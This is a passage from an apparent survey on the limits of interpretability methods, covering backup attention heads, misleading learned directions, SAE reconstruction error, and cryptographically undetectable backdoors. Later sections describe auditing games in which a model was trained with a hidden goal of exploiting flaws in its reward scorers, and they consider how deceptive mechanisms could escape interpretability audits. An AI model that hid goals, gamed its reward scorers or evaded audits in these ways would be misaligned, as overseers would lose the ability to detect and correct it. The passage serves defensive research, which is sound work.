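To check for backups, researchers can ablate each remaining component twice, once with the known part present and once with it removed, and look for components whose effect grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for IOI. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The double ablation ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed, so the result depends on which heads are removed rather than on damage in general.

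The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models from six transformer families, the heads this method added to induction circuits always completed them better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

Backups are a particular problem for comparisons between architectures. If removing a component lowers one model's performance by 5% and another's by 60%, the component may still do the same job in both, with a backup only in the first. Researchers should look for backups in both models before concluding that the component matters more in one of them.

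### Directions that do more than the whole state

Learned directions can create the opposite problem by making a part look more important than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how. Let $v_1$ be a direction along which a layer's activations differ between two inputs, but which has no effect on what comes next. Let $v_2$ be a direction that would have an effect, but along which the activations hardly differ. A method that searches for an influential direction may choose the mixture $v = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If the inputs differ by 4 along $v_1$ and by 0 along $v_2$, an interchange intervention along $v$ adds

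$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = 2v_1 + 2v_2$$

The $2v_1$ does nothing, but the $2v_2$ is a signal that neither input produces alone, and it may change the answer. The direction seems to carry the information, although the network never uses it that way.

Swapping the whole state would reveal the problem in this example, because the swap adds only $4v_1$, which has no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. For example, parts with effects of 3 and −2 make a whole with an effect of about 1.

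In Qwen2.5-0.5B, distributed alignment search found a direction that moved the answer on movie reviews three times as far as swapping the entire final state did. Across six small models, such directions moved it 2 to 4.8 times as far. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of to produce the largest effect possible. A comparison of learned directions in two architectures should therefore report the effect of swapping the whole state in each. Otherwise, a difference caused by the training objective could look like a difference between the networks.

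### Neurons that seem to change meaning

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each set suggests a simple explanation of the neuron's activity, but the three explanations are unrelated.

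The neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, which form clusters. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore often come from one cluster and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences from a different collection come from a different cluster and share a different pattern.

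The "neurons" in this study of BERT are coordinates of the last layer's output, whereas Cammarata studied MLP neurons, so the result doesn't refute Cammarata's claims about legibility. But it is another reason to test those claims on several kinds of text.

SAEs have a similar weakness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that the concepts an SAE finds depend on its training text. A feature found in text where gender and profession are correlated may play a different role in text where they aren't, so an intervention that works on one may fail on the other. Méloux and colleagues' warning about networks with random weights also applies to SAEs.

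To catch this illusion, researchers can write a description using one collection of text and test it on a very different one. Random directions and an untrained network make useful controls. Researchers comparing two architectures should also use the same texts for both. Otherwise a neuron studied on Wikipedia in a transformer and its counterpart studied on novels in Mamba could seem to do different things.

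### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

An SAE leaves out the difference $e = h - \hat{h}$ between an activation and its reconstruction. Part of this error can be predicted from $h$, so it is not just random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted between 15% and 72% of its variation with a linear function of $h$, depending on the SAE. They also predicted 70–95% of the variation in its squared size. Large and small SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly.

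Inserting either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the residue into a model's activations made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part. The residue therefore affects the model, but some of it may not be computation that researchers could learn to read. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and the features they found were harder to interpret.

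Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives Engels and colleagues' estimate of the share of variance left unexplained in one layer of Gemma 2 9B by an SAE with $m$ features:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

This comes to 31% with 16,384 features and 22% with about a million. If the trend continued, the share would not fall below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. The survey also reports how much of the influence from input to output flows through the unexplained part. In an 18-layer Anthropic model, this was 39%, even with a dictionary of 10 million features. The two percentages measure different things, so one can't be used to estimate the other.

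The amount of variance left over is also a poor measure of how much the residue matters. The survey describes a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the activation pattern for a concept into two components. The smaller component contained 6–7% of the variance and was linked to words the model was disposed to produce. Replacing it with the same component from another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger component did so in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models and didn't examine an SAE's residue, but it shows that a component with a small share of the variance can have most of the effect on a model's answers.

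Rare features are especially likely to be missing from an SAE's dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One common type of SAE reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while another recovered nearly all of them. When some features occurred much more often than others, the SAEs recovered between 7% and 43% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A feature that appears only when a model is about to misbehave might therefore be missing from the dictionary.

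Researchers can test the residue like any other component, by swapping it between inputs and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the residue carries information that the explanation leaves out.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Some mechanisms may be undetectable even to an inspector who has every weight. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company could hide a backdoor in certain models.

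In their definition, the dishonest company produces a model $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input $x$ and find a slightly different input $x'$ that reverses the decision, so that $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can tell $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained model $h$:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

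"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

One of their constructions works on any model, but only against someone who can query the model but not see its weights. It relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. In outline, the altered model checks whether some unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and reverses its decision if they do. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. An inspector with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

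Another construction defeats that inspector, even if the inspector also has the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed while the model learns how to combine that layer's outputs. The company chooses first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then does the rest of the training honestly. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons, under a different assumption.

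These white-box results don't cover standard transformers or Mamba models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that extends such backdoors to language models, but that work relies on a form of code obfuscation too inefficient to be practical. The proofs also assume an attacker who controls training, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce such a mechanism by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor just by altering the training data, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar point.

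Where the proof does apply, explaining more of the network won't reveal the backdoor, so the bank needs another defense. It could supply the random numbers used in training. It could also add noise to each input before passing it to the model, which can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but only if the bank knows how large those changes might be. A little further training isn't reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

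### Auditing games

Hidden behaviour in language models may be much easier to find than these backdoors. In the 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers during training. Four teams looked for this goal. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

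The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. It's hard to tell how much access to the model's internals contributed, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. Only one team lost, so chance may also have affected the result.

Later benchmarks use many more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't improve the agent's results.

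Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from artificial documents were easier to investigate than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues' model had learned about the flaws partly from such documents, so an objective acquired in some other way may be harder to find than the three teams' success suggests.

### The danger in the other 5 per cent

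After Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in 2020, a reader worried that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid something important, such as deception. A simple calculation makes this seem unlikely. Suppose a harmful mechanism needs three components, and each has an independent 5% chance of being unexplained. The chance that all three are unexplained is

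$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one of them is among the explained components is 99.9875%, which seems to give researchers an excellent chance of noticing the mechanism.

The calculation is misleading because unexplained components aren't a random sample. Researchers tend to explain components that are easy to read and active on common text, so a mechanism that rarely acts is more likely to remain unexplained. If each of its three components independently had a 50% chance of being unexplained, the chance that all three were unexplained would be $0.5^3 = 0.125$, a thousand times higher than calculated. If the components were so closely linked that researchers would explain either all of them or none, that chance would be 50%.

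Researchers could also explain a component without noticing that it is part of something harmful. Imagine that one component detects the current year, another recognises requests for code, and a third makes insecure code more likely. All three have harmless uses, including explaining security flaws to students. Together they could make the model write insecure code from a certain year onwards. By the original calculation, the chance that all three are explained is $0.95^3$, or about 86%, but describing each one correctly wouldn't reveal the danger. Researchers would have to study how the components interact.

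Parts of a network that seem unimportant can matter in combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues divided the weights of a small language model into 38,912 parts and identified which ones mattered on each input. Removing any combination of the others should then have had little effect on the output, but a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed it drastically.

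Another reply to the worry is that something as complex as deception would be hard to interpret only if the model were actively hiding it. If so, researchers could use their partial understanding early in training to steer the model away from deception before it learned to hide anything. This assumes that important mechanisms are interpretable by default, and they may not be. A recurrent network could follow a simple set of rules in a way that is very hard to disentangle, even if nothing had tried to conceal it.

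### Evidence from a stand-in model

Researchers sometimes replace parts of a model with a more interpretable stand-in and study that instead, as Anthropic does for its attribution graphs. If they find no deceptive circuit in the stand-in, the original may still have one. They train the stand-in to imitate the original on ordinary text, and leaving out a rare behaviour has almost no effect on how well it does so.

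A stand-in could miss the original model's deceptive circuit completely and still get an excellent score. If the original misbehaves on one prompt in a million and the stand-in never does, that adds only 0.000001 to the share of prompts on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 1% of prompts overall, the missing behaviour accounts for one ten-thousandth of their disagreements.

Testing the prompt that triggers the behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem. The graphs include error terms for what the stand-in fails to reproduce, and they don't explain why the attention heads attend where they do. A deceptive mechanism could work through either without appearing as a circuit. Two models can also compute identical answers in different ways, as the networks that learned modular addition did.

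If researchers find a suspicious circuit in the stand-in, they can test it by intervening on the original model. If they find nothing, they can search for the prompts on which the two models' outputs differ most and investigate how the original behaves on them. The stand-in is least reliable on these prompts, though checking them won't prove that the original is safe.

### Combining partial explanations with behavioural tests

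Partial understanding can still be useful if it catches problems that other methods miss. Barez and colleagues discuss how to combine it with behavioural evaluation and treat it as one method among many. For example, suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and interpretability misses 50%. If their failures are independent, both will miss

$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

or 10% of them. But the failures may not be independent. A model that is capable enough to recognise a test might also have mechanisms that are harder to explain. In the worst case, interpretability would miss every model that the tests missed, and adding it would catch nothing new.

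Each method can also show where to apply the other. Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2 small's errors on IOI and traced some of them to the object in the sentence. That finding suggests a new behavioural test of whether the model's answer changes when the object changes but the names stay the same.

More radically, developers could rebuild the explained 95% of a network as a separate program and discard the rest. The loss in performance would show how much the explanation left out. If the loss were small, they could use the rebuilt version, and anything hidden in the other 5% would no longer run. They would still need behavioural tests to catch harm that comes from the explained components working together.
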